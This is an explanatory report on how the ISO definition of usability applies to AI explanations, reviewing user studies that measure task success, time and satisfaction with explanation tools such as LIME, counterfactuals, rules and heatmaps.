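# Usability of AI explanations: the ISO definition and the measurement of task success, cognitive load and satisfaction

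## What does the ISO standard mean by usability?

An AI explanation is information about why an AI system produced an output or how the system works. Developers add explanations so that people can check the output, act on it or dispute it. An explanation's usability depends on whether people can do these things with it. The concept of usability comes from ergonomics, the study of how people interact with the systems around them.

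Suppose a loan officer at a bank is reviewing a request for 15,000 euros. The bank's AI system returns "reject" above a bar chart of reasons: a long red bar for existing debt, a shorter red bar for a recent change of job, and a green bar for income. The officer has to refuse the loan, grant it or pass the file to a colleague. Calling the chart "usable" could mean that she can read it, that she likes it, that she decides faster with it, or that she makes fewer mistakes. She could find the chart clear and pleasant and still turn away people who would have repaid.

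The best-known definition of usability comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Its standard *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (ISO 9241-11, 2018) defines usability as the extent to which specified users can achieve specified goals effectively, efficiently and with satisfaction in a specified context of use. ISO confirmed this edition in 2023, so it is still current.

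The word "specified" is important because it requires an evaluator to name the users, the goals and the context before measuring usability, and nobody can identify all of these from the chart alone.

### Users, goals and context of use

ISO considers anyone who interacts with the system a user, including people who operate it, use its output or maintain it. The loan officer is a user, and so is the engineer who opens the same chart to find out why rejections jumped last month. The applicant is a user if the bank sends her the reasons and she uses them to prepare a better application. If the bank doesn't share the chart with her, she is only a stakeholder, ISO's term for people and organisations that can affect a decision or be affected by it. A chart that suits the engineer may be useless to the applicant, and a trainee may need information from it that an officer with twenty years' experience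 does not.

In the standard, a goal is an intended outcome, and a task is the set of activities a person does to reach it. The officer's goal is to lend to people who will repay and to refuse people who won't. Her tasks are reading the chart, comparing it with the payslips and perhaps phoning the employer. The distinction matters when someone tests the chart. An evaluator can score a task like "Name the factor with the longest bar" in seconds, but an officer could do it perfectly without getting any closer to her goal.

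The context of use is the combination of users, goals and tasks, resources, and environment. The environment includes technical, physical, social and organisational factors. For example, one bank may require a manager's signature when an officer overrides the AI, while another requires only the click of a button. The same chart explaining the AI's output might improve decisions at the second bank but change nothing at the first, because officers there have stopped overriding the AI.

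Usability is an outcome of use and, as ISO writes, "not an attribute of a product". Attributes such as legible labels and sensible colours can contribute to usability, but they are not the same thing. ISO adds that the concept is broader than "ease-of-use" or "user friendliness". An explanation is therefore usable only for particular people, tasks and settings, and a claim such as "bar charts of reasons are usable" is incomplete without them.

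For the same reason, the first edition of the standard, ISO's *Ergonomic requirements for office work with visual display terminals (VDTs)* (1998), warns evaluators to take care in generalising a result to a context with different users, tasks or environments. It also warns that a short test may miss infrequent events such as intermittent system errors. If the AI in the loan case is wrong about one application in fifty, an officer who tries out the chart on ten files has about an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of meeting no AI error, so the test would probably not show how she copes with one.

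### Effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction

Effectiveness is the accuracy and completeness with which users achieve their goals. For the officer, accuracy could be the share of her decisions that are right, and completeness the share of her files that she gets to a decision. (Knowing which decisions are right is awkward in itself, since nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have paid the money back. Evaluators can get round this with old loans whose outcome the bank already knows.)

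A user can score differently on accuracy and completeness. Bevan's *INTERNATIONAL ISO DIS 9241-11*, a 1994 draft of the first edition, offers a way to combine the two by expressing both as percentages and multiplying them. Suppose one officer decides 45 of 50 files and gets 36 of them right. Her completeness is 90% and her accuracy is 80%, so her combined score is 72%. A colleague who decides all 50 and also gets 36 right has 100% completeness and 72% accuracy, which gives the same score. But the first officer made 9 wrong decisions and the second made 14. The draft advises keeping the two measures separate where trading one against the other would be inappropriate, and lending looks like such a case.

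ISO defines efficiency as the resources used in relation to the results achieved. Typical resources are time, human effort, costs and materials. If the chart adds two minutes to each file and the officer handles forty files a day, it adds eighty minutes to her daily work. That extra time may be justified, but only if the chart improves her decisions.

Satisfaction is how far the user's physical, cognitive and emotional responses to use meet her needs and expectations. These responses include eyestrain from small print, the officer's sense that she follows the reasons, and her unease at having to defend a refusal she doesn't believe in. ISO notes that anticipated use can influence satisfaction with actual use. For example, an officer whose manager promised her an AI that justifies every decision may resent a chart that pleases a colleague who expected nothing.

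The definition does not rank effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction, or imply that they rise and fall together. ISO treats accessibility, user experience and avoidance of harm from use as other outcomes alongside usability, and harm can fall on any stakeholder. If the evaluator sets the goal as "correct lending decisions", wrongly refusing an applicant lowers effectiveness. If the goal is "clear the queue by five o'clock", the chart can do very well on usability, and the evaluation will record the harm to the applicant, if at all, under a separate outcome. The evaluator therefore makes much of the ethical judgement when choosing the goal, before measuring anything.

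ISO also defines a use error as something a user does, or fails to do, that leads to a different result from the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected. The term includes being unable to finish a task and errors the user doesn't notice, but excludes system malfunctions. ISO prefers "use error" to "user error" to avoid assigning blame in advance, since these errors can come from a mismatch between the user, the interface, the task and the environment.

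It is a use error if the officer takes the long red bar to mean strong evidence in the applicant's favour, and a malfunction if the server fails and the chart comes up blank. A harder case, and the one people worry about most with AI, is when the system outputs "reject" for somebody who would have repaid and the officer goes along with it. The software ran as built, so "malfunction" fits badly. "Use error" arguably fits, because her acceptance led to a result she did not expect, though she will probably never find out that the applicant would have repaid. The definition, which ISO adapted from a standard for medical devices, does not settle which term applies.

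### What changed between the editions

The core sentence of the definition has barely moved since 1998. ISO lists four main changes around it.

The standard's scope has widened from products to include systems and services, which makes it easier to apply to explanations, since they are seldom products themselves. ISO also counts user documentation, help and training as part of an interactive system where appropriate, and a chart of the reasons for an AI's output fits easily among these.

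The 2018 edition also widened the range of goals to include personal and organisational outcomes. A loan officer's wish to learn what distinguishes good borrowers from bad now counts as a goal, as does a bank's wish to be able to defend its refusals to a regulator.

ISO now defines efficiency by relating resources to "the results achieved". In 1998 it related them to the accuracy and completeness with which users achieve goals, and gave ratios as examples, such as effectiveness divided by time. Such a ratio suits continuous output, like usable copies of a report per hour of labour, better than a single decision. Under the 1998 definition, a wrong decision automatically lowered efficiency. The new wording is looser, so whether a wrong decision does so depends on what the evaluator counts as a result. If any decision counts, an officer who approves every file without examining it is extremely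 efficient.

The definition of satisfaction has broadened the most. In 1998 it meant freedom from discomfort and positive attitudes towards the product. An officer who feels no discomfort and likes the chart would count as satisfied under that definition even if the chart lacks information she needs, but she might not under the 2018 definition.

### Where cognitive load fits

Cognitive load is the demand that a task and its materials place on a person's limited mental capacity. Mental effort is the capacity that the person actually devotes to the task. The 2018 ISO standard defines neither term, but they could fit under "Human effort expended", which is listed under efficiency (clause 6.3.3), and "Cognitive responses", which is listed under satisfaction (clause 6.4.3).

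Whether mental effort is treated as a resource or as part of the user's response affects how a rating is interpreted. If the officer reports that the chart took a lot of concentration, an efficiency measure compares that effort with what she got from it. A satisfaction measure considers whether the effort was more than she needed or expected, and an officer who likes to be thorough may not mind it at all. ISO already included both in 1998, when it listed mental effort among the resources for efficiency and the acceptability of the workload among the ratings for satisfaction.

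Bevan's draft includes an annex on workload, which refers to questionnaires for measuring it. According to the annex, too much load makes people miss information and make errors, but too little causes boredom and a lack of vigilance. When load is too low, raising the demand would improve efficiency. A chart that makes agreement effortless could leave the officer less alert to the file.

### No method and no pass mark

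ISO states in the scope of the 2018 edition that the standard describes no specific processes or methods for design or evaluation, and the annex on measurement is for information only. ISO went somewhat further in the 1998 edition, advising at least one measure each for effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction, but added that there is "no general rule" for choosing or combining them, because their relative importance depends on the context and the purpose. A separate standard from ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission, *Systems and software engineering*, covers what a usability evaluation report should contain.

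The standard sets no threshold either. According to Bevan's draft, the target depends on the requirements for the product and the needs of the organisation that sets it. Even a ten-minute target can take several forms, such as an average of ten minutes, ten minutes for every user, or ten minutes for 90% of users. If nine of ten loan officers need 6 minutes for a file and the tenth needs 30, the average is 8.4 minutes. The chart then meets the average and 90% targets but fails the target for every user. Because someone has to choose the measures and the target, the claim "The explanation met the ISO standard for usability" is close to meaningless on its own.

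### Kinds of explanation and the basics of a user study

The officer's chart is a feature attribution, an explanation that shows how much each input contributed to an output. She could instead have seen a counterfactual, example-based or rule-based explanation. A counterfactual explanation shows what change in the input would have changed the output, for example that the system would have returned "accept" if the applicant had owed 4,000 euros less. An example-based explanation shows similar past applicants and what happened to their loans. A rule-based explanation gives a condition, for example that the system rejects anyone whose debts exceed 40% of income and who has held a job for less than a year. All of these can be local, meaning they concern one output, as the chart does. A global explanation concerns the system's behaviour as a whole, such as which inputs matter most across all applications.

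To find out whether any of these explanations helps, researchers run user studies in which participants work through a set of cases under two or more conditions. Ideally, the conditions differ in only one respect. This matches ISO's 1998 description of evaluation, in which one element of a work system varies and the rest are treated as fixed. If the chart is the element being tested, the AI's prediction should stay fixed, so the baseline is a prediction-only condition in which people see "reject" with no reasons. Comparing officers who have the AI and the chart with officers who have neither would mix the effect of the prediction with the effect of the chart.

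In a between-subjects design, each participant works under one randomly assigned condition. Because people differ a lot in skill, such a study needs many participants before a difference between the groups means much. In a within-subjects design, each participant works under every condition, so each officer is compared with herself and the study needs fewer participants. The drawback is carry-over, where working under one condition affects how a participant works under the next. An officer who has spent an hour with charts that repeatedly flag debt may keep looking for debt once the charts are removed, so her work without them is no longer a true baseline. Researchers vary the order of the conditions between participants to even this out. This works well enough for the effects of practice and tiredness, but participants still remember what they learned from the charts.

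## How has the ISO definition been applied to AI explanations?

The ISO definition does not specify the users, goals or measures, so anyone who applies it to an AI explanation has to choose them. To do this, one pair of researchers wrote ten questions about an explanation tool and answered them from their own experience. Another pair ran experiments in which people took a quiz, worked against a timer and rated the tool they had used.

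### Explaining a rain forecast

Dieber and Kirrane (2020), in *Why model why?*, evaluated LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a popular program that produces feature attributions. LIME makes small changes to one input, records the model's outputs, fits a simple formula to the results and draws its weights as bars. It needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works with any model.

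The researchers trained four models on Australian weather records to predict whether it would rain the next day, and used LIME to explain individual forecasts. Each LIME display showed the probabilities of rain and no rain, a bar for each of the most influential weather measurements, and a table of the measurements themselves.

They then interviewed six people, all academics or students. Three knew some machine learning, and none knew about explainable AI. After a quick introduction to rain prediction and the models, the interviewees looked at a LIME display and said whether they knew why the model had made its prediction. According to the paper's text, only one of the six could say that the bars showed the reason, although the results table appears to show that two could. All six had trouble with the bars, partly because the numbers did not seem to add up. On average, they rated how well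 they could interpret the display at 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 10.

Next, the interviewer explained each part of the display and showed participants a second display for a different forecast. The average rating rose to 7.66, and each person's rating went up by at least 3.5 points. Four people now read the graphs correctly but still did not know where the probabilities came from.

The rise is large, but the introduction may not account for all of it. The interviewees had already had some practice, the new display showed a different case, and no comparison group saw both displays without the introduction. The interviewer also did not ask again why the model had made its prediction, so the two ratings show that people felt more able to interpret the display, but not how much more often they were right.

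### Ten questions from the ISO definition

For the other half of their evaluation, Dieber and Kirrane turned effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction into ten questions about LIME.

Four questions concern effectiveness: how complete the explanation of a single prediction is, how complete the explanation of the whole model is, whether someone could misinterpret accurate results, and what harm that could do. The researchers judged the explanation of a single prediction incomplete because the display doesn't show how the bars relate to the probabilities. In one display, the bar for afternoon humidity counted 0.31 towards rain, yet the model's predicted probability of rain was only 0.21. Other bars can count against rain and offset the humidity, but a reader has to work that out alone. LIME also had no function for explaining the whole model, so the researchers copied 200 explanations into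 a spreadsheet, 50 for each model. They saw a real risk of misinterpretation. The harm would depend on the use, from a wrong rain forecast to deaths if the model were part of an automated defence system.

Three questions about efficiency cover how much time LIME takes, what other resources it needs and whether it is tiring to use. LIME was free and produced each explanation quickly, but outdated documentation slowed the set-up and the copying took hours.

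The last three cover the evaluators' attitude to the tool, the emotions it arouses and how satisfying the result is. Dieber and Kirrane started out enthusiastic, grew frustrated with the documentation, and ended up pleased with what they had learned about their models.

The researchers answered the ten questions themselves rather than putting them to the interviewees, and they did not measure anyone's errors or working time. The questions make a sensible checklist, but they have no scoring scale, and an analyst who already knew LIME might give very different answers about time and frustration. The journal version, *A novel model usability evaluation framework (MUsE) for explainable artificial intelligence* (2022), introduces the name Model Usability Evaluation for the checklist and cites the 2018 edition of the ISO standard as its basis, whereas the preprint cites the 1998 edition.

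### Explaining a refused loan

In *From Philosophy to Interfaces*, Sovrano and Vitali (2021) took the same definition from ISO 9241-210, a related standard on human-centred design, and measured each part of it in a user study. Effectiveness was the users' score on a quiz, efficiency was the time they took, and satisfaction was their rating on an adapted version of the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire.

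The study used a copy of an IBM demonstration in which a neural network rejects a loan application from a customer called John. A program called the Contrastive Explanations Method (CEM) gives a kind of counterfactual explanation by listing what would have to change for the network to approve the loan. The baseline group saw this page and could search the web for anything else they needed. The other group saw the same page with clickable terms. Clicking a term such as "credit inquiry" opened an overview that used text from about sixty web pages to answer basic questions about the term, such as why, how and what. The design follows the philosopher Peter Achinstein, who holds that explaining something means answering a question with the intention of producing understanding.

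The researchers recruited 103 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and kept 97 after checking for careless answers. Of these, 48 used the baseline and 49 used the clickable version. The seven quiz questions included "What is an inquiry (in this context)?" and "How can an account become delinquent?"

People with the clickable version scored higher on the quiz (p = 0.036). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two versions were equally good. There are 48 × 49 = 2,352 ways to pair a baseline user with a user of the clickable version. The published test statistic, U = 931, is the number of pairs in which the baseline user did better, counting ties as half. The user of the clickable version therefore did better in about 60% of pairs, a modest advantage. The test was also one-sided, so it covered only a difference in the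 direction the researchers expected. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.07, above their limit of 0.05.

The median user of the clickable version, however, took about two minutes longer and was slightly less satisfied, though neither difference was statistically significant. On one questionnaire item, people found the clickable version significantly more cumbersome (p = 0.004).

### The same loan system with unpaid students

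In a follow-up, Sovrano and Vitali (2021), in *Generating User-Centred Explanations via Illocutionary Question Answering*, recruited 68 students from their university. They used the loan system again, now with a customer called Mary, and added a system that estimates a patient's risk of heart disease and shows feature attributions. Each student worked with one of three tools:

- a static page with links to more than fifty printed pages' worth of background text
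- a clickable version whose overviews answered only "how" and "why"
- a fuller version that answered more kinds of question and let students type in their own.

The table compares the richest tool with the plainest in both experiments.

| Measure | Loan, paid participants | Loan, students | Heart disease, students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz score | higher (p = 0.036) | higher (p = 0.009) | higher (p = 0.032) |
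| Time | longer, not significant (p = 0.125) | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Satisfaction | lower, not significant (p = 0.245) | higher, just short of significant (p = 0.054) | no clear difference |

The student results are weaker evidence than they appear from the p-values, because comparing three tools takes three tests for each measure, and each test adds another chance of a false positive. The usual correction divides the 0.05 threshold by three, to about 0.017. Of the results in the student columns, only the higher quiz score on the loan system is still significant at that threshold, as Sovrano and Vitali acknowledge.

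The main analysis also excluded many students, keeping only those who got at least one answer right, completed a questionnaire on how much they enjoy thinking, and scored in the middle range on it. All three students who got no answers right on the loan quiz had used the fullest tool. Excluding them raised that group's average, which may explain part of its lead.

The paid participants leaned towards the plain tool and the students towards the richer one. Sovrano and Vitali attribute this to motivation. People who are paid for finishing want to finish quickly, so they dislike a tool with more to read. The students were unpaid and learned after each question whether they had got it right, which gave them a reason to care about their scores. This is plausible, but the plain tool also differed between the two experiments. The paid participants had a short page plus whatever they chose to look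 up on the web. The students' version came with a mass of text, so they might have found almost any interactive tool more pleasant.

### Which object and which goal?

In both projects it is hard to tell what was being evaluated. The LIME interviewees complained about the colours and asked for a legend and titles, which are faults of the display, not of the attributions. Their ratings rose from 3.66 to 7.66 out of 10 after an introduction to the display, with no change to LIME. Since ISO's idea of a system can include help and training, an evaluator could reasonably judge the display with or without the introduction. If the target were 5, the display would pass only with the introduction.

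Sovrano and Vitali's experiments have the same problem, since every group saw the CEM output and only the material around it varied. The experiments therefore measured the value of the extra text and the means of finding it. Measuring the value of the AI explanation itself would need a prediction-only baseline. Sovrano and Vitali acknowledge that their evaluation entangles the explanation with the interface. Their results for the loan system illustrate this. Some quiz answers were on the opening page of all three tools, yet students with the fullest tool got more of these right than students with the how-and-why version (p = 0.008).

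The object could also be the whole AI system. *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (2024) warns that the quality of the underlying model can skew an evaluation of its explanations, and that researchers rarely acknowledge this. For example, Dieber and Kirrane's most accurate rain model overall, XGBoost, was right 85% of the time but caught only 46% of rainy days. Their logistic regression model was right 79% of the time and caught 77% of rainy days, although about half of its rain warnings were false alarms. LIME draws the same kind of display for both. Someone who carries an umbrella only when the model forecasts rain would be caught without one on 54 of 100 rainy days with XGBoost and on 23 with logistic regression. If an evaluator counts those days, LIME will look much better with logistic regression, even if people understand the two displays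 equally well.

The choice of goal matters just as much. CEM gave Mary three changes that would turn her refusal into an approval:

- raise the average age of her accounts from 73 to 80 months
- raise the share of her accounts that were never delinquent (behind on payments) from 87% to 89%
- let the time since her last credit inquiry go from 0 to 2 months.

The list suits Mary's goal if she wants to know what kept her from being approved, because it is short and specific, and she could probably repeat it correctly after one reading. It is little help for understanding how the network treats applicants in general, because it covers only her own case.

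If she wants the loan, the list may mislead her. Suppose 3 of her 23 accounts have been delinquent, so 87% have a clean record. Waiting resolves the inquiry and the age of the accounts, but not the old delinquencies. Opening four new accounts would raise the share with a clean record to 24 of 27, or 89%, but it would also cut the average age from 73 months to 62, so she would have to wait another 18 months to reach 80. An explanation can therefore be accurate about the model and easy to read but still be a poor guide to what to do.

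Sovrano and Vitali chose a different goal, answering their quiz questions. Four of the seven loan questions are about credit in general, such as the meaning of "inquiry". In the heart disease quiz, only three of the eighteen questions are about the system's assessment of the patient, and most of the others are like "What is LDL?" (a type of cholesterol). A high score on such a quiz is mainly evidence that people found background information. Learning about credit or cholesterol can be a legitimate goal for someone using an AI system, but the score is only weak evidence that they understood the AI or would make better decisions with it.

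### What the newer standards say

In September 2025, ISO/IEC (2025) published TS 6254, a technical specification on the explainability of AI systems. It defines explainability as a property of an AI system that lets a given audience "comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". This aim is narrower than in ISO 9241-11, where users may have any goal. However, the specification adds that an explanation's usefulness can depend a lot on who receives it and what they do with it. A developer who wants to fix the system needs details of its inner workings that a loan applicant might not understand.

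For such an applicant, ISO/IEC allows an explanation to favour comprehension and control over faithfulness to the system's inner workings. Mary might find an explanation more useful if it left out the factors she can't change. But if she wanted to challenge the refusal as unfair, those could be the factors she most needed to see.

The specification also defines two concepts that an evaluator could turn into tests. "Simulatability" is people's ability to apply the system's criteria in their heads and arrive at its output. "Behavioural accuracy" is how closely the system's actual decisions match the outcomes that an explanation leads to. Both concern agreement with the AI, including when the AI is wrong. Annex C, on concerns and limitations, is for information only. In ISO/IEC's 2025 draft, it has headings for ease of use, information overload, misinterpretation and excessive persuasion.

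Two standards from a separate family on software quality were revised in 2023. ISO/IEC 25010 covers product quality, meaning the properties of the software, and ISO/IEC 25019 covers quality in use, meaning what happens when people use it. In 25010, "usability" is now called "interaction capability", as the software architecture website arc42 notes. The new name fits ISO 9241-11, which does not treat usability as a property of the product.

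ISO/IEC (2023) extended this family to AI with ISO/IEC 25059, which supplies terms for specifying, measuring and evaluating the quality of AI systems. A revised edition is in draft as *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025) from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), and voting on it closed in March 2026. The draft lists transparency under both product quality and quality in use, and defines it as the degree to which appropriate information about the AI system reaches the relevant stakeholders. A bank could meet that definition by sending Mary her three-item list, whether or not she could use it. ISO/IEC (2024) nevertheless lists transparency among the dimensions of usability in TS 25058, its guidance on evaluating AI systems. TS 6254 treats transparency as separate from explainability.

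The scope and definitions of TS 6254 and 25059 don't set a usability measure for explanations, such as a required quiz score, time limit or satisfaction rating. Researchers haven't settled on one either. *Explainability in Focus*, by Stumpf, Teso and Daly, summarises a 2025 seminar on evaluating explainable AI, where the need for standardised metrics was still one of the main themes.

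## How is task success measured, and do explanations raise it?

Experiments on AI explanations usually measure effectiveness by task success, meaning whether or how often a person completes the study's task correctly. AI advice usually makes people more accurate than they are on their own. Adding an explanation to the advice raises accuracy further in some experiments and makes no clear difference in others. The results differ partly because researchers choose different tasks and comparisons.

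### Counting correct answers

A single percentage can hide the difference between accuracy and completeness. Suppose a loan officer receives ten files, decides eight and gets six right. Her completeness is 80%, her accuracy on the files she decided is 75%, and she got 60% of the ten files right.

Suppose that without the explanation she would have decided all ten files and also got six right. Her accuracy on attempted files would have been 60%, so an evaluator using only that measure would credit the explanation with a 15-point gain. But the explanation would only have reduced her wrong decisions by two, without increasing the number she got right.

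Most experiments require an answer to every case, which fixes completeness at 100% for everyone who finishes. Researchers may exclude people who don't finish. For example, in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) gave 56 factory workers 35 minutes to inspect 200 product images and excluded six who ran out of time. The main result held when they included those six.

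Accuracy can also mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. Only 28 of the 200 products were defective, so a worker who approved everything would have been right 86% of the time without finding any defects. The researchers therefore used balanced accuracy, the average of a worker's accuracy on faultless products and on defective ones. Someone who approves everything scores (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%, the same as someone who guesses.

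### Four kinds of task

Deciding with AI advice is the task closest to the loan officer's real goal. She sees the AI's output, with or without an explanation, and makes her own decision. Researchers then compare her decision with the known outcome. A higher score means her decisions improved, but it doesn't show why. She may have understood the chart or just agreed more often with an AI that is usually right.

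In forward simulation, the user predicts the AI's output from the inputs. This tests whether the user knows how the AI behaves, which ISO/IEC calls simulatability. It doesn't test whether the user knows which applicants will repay. When the AI is wrong about an applicant, the user must give the same wrong answer to be marked correct.

In counterfactual simulation, the officer predicts what the AI would output if an input changed, for example if the applicant owed 4,000 euros less. In a harder version, the officer must find a change that reverses the output. This skill is useful to an applicant who wants to know what to do next, but a high score doesn't mean that the applicant could make the change or that making it would help her repay the loan.

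Researchers can also test whether people find the AI's errors by including wrong outputs and counting how many the officer rejects. This is the most direct test of an explanation meant to help people check the AI. But an officer who rejects every output catches every error, so the count means little without the share of correct outputs she accepted.

### Predicting the AI from rules or weights

*Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) used both kinds of simulation to compare two popular types of explanation. One was a set of rules, drawn as a flowchart that branches left or right depending on whether a measurement is above a threshold. The other was a list of weights. To use it, people multiply each measurement by its weight, add up the results and check whether the total is above or below zero.

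The explanations described two neural networks, one that sorted wines by quality and one that sorted mushrooms by edibility. The 340 participants saw only the labels "Type 1" and "Type 2", so they couldn't use what they knew about wine or mushrooms. Each participant worked with rules, weights or a mixture. They predicted the AI's output for 40 cases and learned the right answer after each one. In another 40 cases, they changed one measurement to try to reverse the output, without feedback. The explanation was on screen for some cases, and for the others participants had to rely on memory.

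In forward simulation, people predict the AI's output, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. With the rules on screen, people predicted correctly in 78.7% of mushroom cases and 74.8% of wine cases, but from memory they got only 63.9% right for each. People given weights instead of rules did about as well from memory as with the weights on screen.

Neither format was better overall. Participants did better with rules than with weights on the mushroom data when the explanation was on screen (78.7% against 65.6%), but better with weights on the wine data when they worked from memory (72.3% against 63.9%). The researchers suggest that rules suited the mushroom data because its measurements relate less linearly to the output and because the mushroom flowchart was slightly smaller.

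Reversing the output was harder. On wine, people with weights succeeded in 43.6% of cases and people with rules in 26.8%, while on mushrooms there was no significant difference between the two groups. People may have understood the explanations and still failed. The rules and weights are simplified copies of the neural network, and the researchers picked cases so that the copy and the network agreed 90% of the time. Once a participant changes a measurement, the copy and the network may disagree on the new case.

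The researchers also built a computer model of how people reason with these explanations, and it suggests how large this problem can be. When the simulated user moved a wine measurement across a threshold in the flowchart, the flowchart's prediction reversed 61.3% of the time, but the network's reversed only 33.2% of the time. A real person could therefore use the flowchart properly and still fail the task, because the score depends on how faithful the explanation is to the network as well as on how well people understand it.

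The paper's times for each way of reasoning are estimates from the same model, such as about 9 seconds for tracing the flowchart and 11 seconds for judging the weights by eye. They are based partly on the assumption that reading an item takes one second and a mental calculation takes two. The human participants took an average of 51 minutes for the whole session.

The accuracy figures are not a measure of usability for the general public, for two reasons. First, the researchers excluded another 300 people who failed questions about the tutorial, so the results describe only the 53% or so who passed. Second, the mushroom network was right about only 78.2% of mushrooms, so someone who predicted its output perfectly and trusted it would still misjudge more than one in five.

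### When a proxy task gives a different answer

Predicting the AI's output is often a proxy task, a simplified stand-in for the task people really have. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether results from a proxy task and a real decision would favour the same explanation.

The researchers showed people 24 photographs of plates of food. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate, and they had it give the wrong answer for six. One kind of explanation showed four photographs of plates that the AI had classed as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised. Each participant who received explanations saw one kind in the first half of the session and the other in the second.

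In the proxy experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and the explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. They were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation. Of the participants, 62% said they would prefer the AI that showed example photographs.

In the other experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, most of them with the AI's advice and explanations. Overall accuracy again did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation. But when the AI was wrong, people gave the right answer 63% of the time with example photographs and 48% with ingredient lists, a difference the proxy experiment did not reveal. Preferences also reversed, with 63% now favouring the ingredient lists.

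A researcher who ran only the proxy experiment would have concluded that the choice of explanation didn't affect performance. Buçinca and colleagues suspect the results differed because people have to study the explanation to answer the proxy task, but can complete the real task after only glancing at the advice.

A small third study fits this account. Eleven people made the real decisions while thinking aloud, which probably made them study the explanations more closely. Eight of them preferred the example photographs, as most people had in the proxy task. These participants were mainly graduate students, while the other groups were online workers, which could also explain the difference.

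The experiment with food photographs means that the results on rules and weights need a separate test before anyone uses them to choose an explanation for loan officers, but one experiment can't show that proxy tasks usually mislead. Proxy tasks are still useful when the goal is to predict the AI, as it may be for an engineer who needs to know how a system will behave after an update.

### Separating the explanation from the advice

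In the real-decision experiment, the 18 people who worked without AI were right 46% of the time, slightly below chance. The 19 who saw the AI's advice without an explanation were right 68% of the time, and the 65 who saw the advice with an explanation were right 74% of the time.

Accuracy was 28 points higher in the last group than in the first. The AI's advice accounts for 22 of those points and the explanations for the other 6. The researchers could separate the two effects because the middle group served as a prediction-only baseline. Without it, a reader could easily have credited the explanations with the whole gain.

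Even the 6 points are less certain than the p-value of 0.02 suggests. The test treated the 2,016 answers from these 84 people as independent, although answers from the same person tend to be similar, and the baseline group was small. But Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results, which is better evidence than the p-value.

Alufaisan and Marusich (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, made the same three-way comparison with real datasets. Seeing an AI prediction tended to improve people's decisions, but there was no conclusive evidence that adding an explanation improved them further. The AI's accuracy was the strongest predictor of people's accuracy. People had some ability to tell when the AI was wrong, and explanations did not significantly change it.

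### Product defects, chest X-rays and loans

Two later experiments compared explanations with the AI's prediction alone, and their results differed. Senoner and colleagues found clear gains from heatmaps, coloured overlays that mark the parts of an image that matter most to the AI's output. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) found no significant gain from dashboards and chatbots that explained loan predictions. ("XAI" is short for explainable AI.) The table shows the results of both experiments beside those for the food photographs.

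| Study | Task | Advice only | Advice and explanation | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues | Fat content | 68% | 74% | 75% |
| Senoner and colleagues | Product defects (balanced accuracy) | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Senoner and colleagues | Chest X-rays (balanced accuracy) | 79.1% | 83.8% | 82.2% |
| He and colleagues | Loans | 62% | 63–67% | 70% |

In every row, people given advice without explanations did worse than the AI alone. Explanations closed most or all of that gap on the first three tasks, but people with explanations beat the AI by only 0.7 points on product defects and 1.6 points on X-rays.

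The defect experiment took place at a Siemens factory in Switzerland, with workers who knew the products. Each worker saw an image of a circuit board, a reference image of a faultless one and a quality score from 0 to 100. A score below 90 suggested a defect. One randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap of the suspected defect. The final sample was 48 workers.

The published averages imply that a typical worker with only the score missed about 5 of the 28 defects and rejected about 8 of the 172 good boards. With the heatmap, a typical worker missed about 2 defects and rejected about 1 good board. Both groups took about five seconds per image, so the heatmap did not slow workers down.

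In the second experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which contained one. Both groups identified 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions. The whole gain in balanced accuracy therefore came from a drop in false alarms, from about 14 to about 10 of the 43 X-rays without lesions. Again, the groups did not differ significantly in speed.

The heatmaps did not help the radiologists find the AI's errors. Radiologists with heatmaps overruled 50.8% of its wrong outputs, compared with 57.7% for those without. Judging by its published scores, the AI was wrong about only five of the 50 X-rays, so the difference is about a third of an X-ray per radiologist. That is too small to show that the heatmaps did harm, but the radiologists' gain came from agreeing with the AI more often when it was right.

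These are strong experiments for this field. The participants were professionals doing realistic work, and the researchers scored both groups the same way and registered their hypotheses and exclusion rules in advance. However, 14% of the images in each experiment showed a defect or lesion, more than these professionals would normally see. Both experiments also tested the same kind of explanation on the same kind of task.

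He and colleagues recruited 306 people to judge ten loan applications. Each person first decided alone, then saw the AI's advice and could change the decision. The control group saw only the advice. The other four groups could also explore several kinds of explanation, including feature attributions, counterfactuals and a tool for testing changes to the application. One group used a dashboard, two used scripted chatbots, and the last used a chatbot running on GPT-4, a language model that newer ones have long surpassed.

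The differences in accuracy between the five groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.059). The best group scored only five percentage points higher than the control group, which is half an application out of ten. Average accuracy across all groups was 64.5%, while anyone who always copied the AI would have scored 70%.

The time differences were much larger. The control group took an average of 22 minutes and the dashboard group 34. The two groups with scripted chatbots took 45 and 52 minutes, and the GPT-4 group took 62. People with GPT-4 spent 40 minutes longer than the control group and scored one point higher. Some of the extra time came from the study's design, which required participants to open at least two explanations in each conversation. A loan officer who was free to skip explanations might see fewer of them and lose less time.

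With the explanations, people's final decisions matched the AI's 85% to 89% of the time, compared with 74% in the control group. But they followed more of the AI's wrong advice as well as more of its right advice, so their accuracy hardly changed.

### What the meta-analyses add

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) combined the results of many experiments in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They found no effect on people's performance when explanations were added to an AI's prediction, compared with showing the prediction alone.

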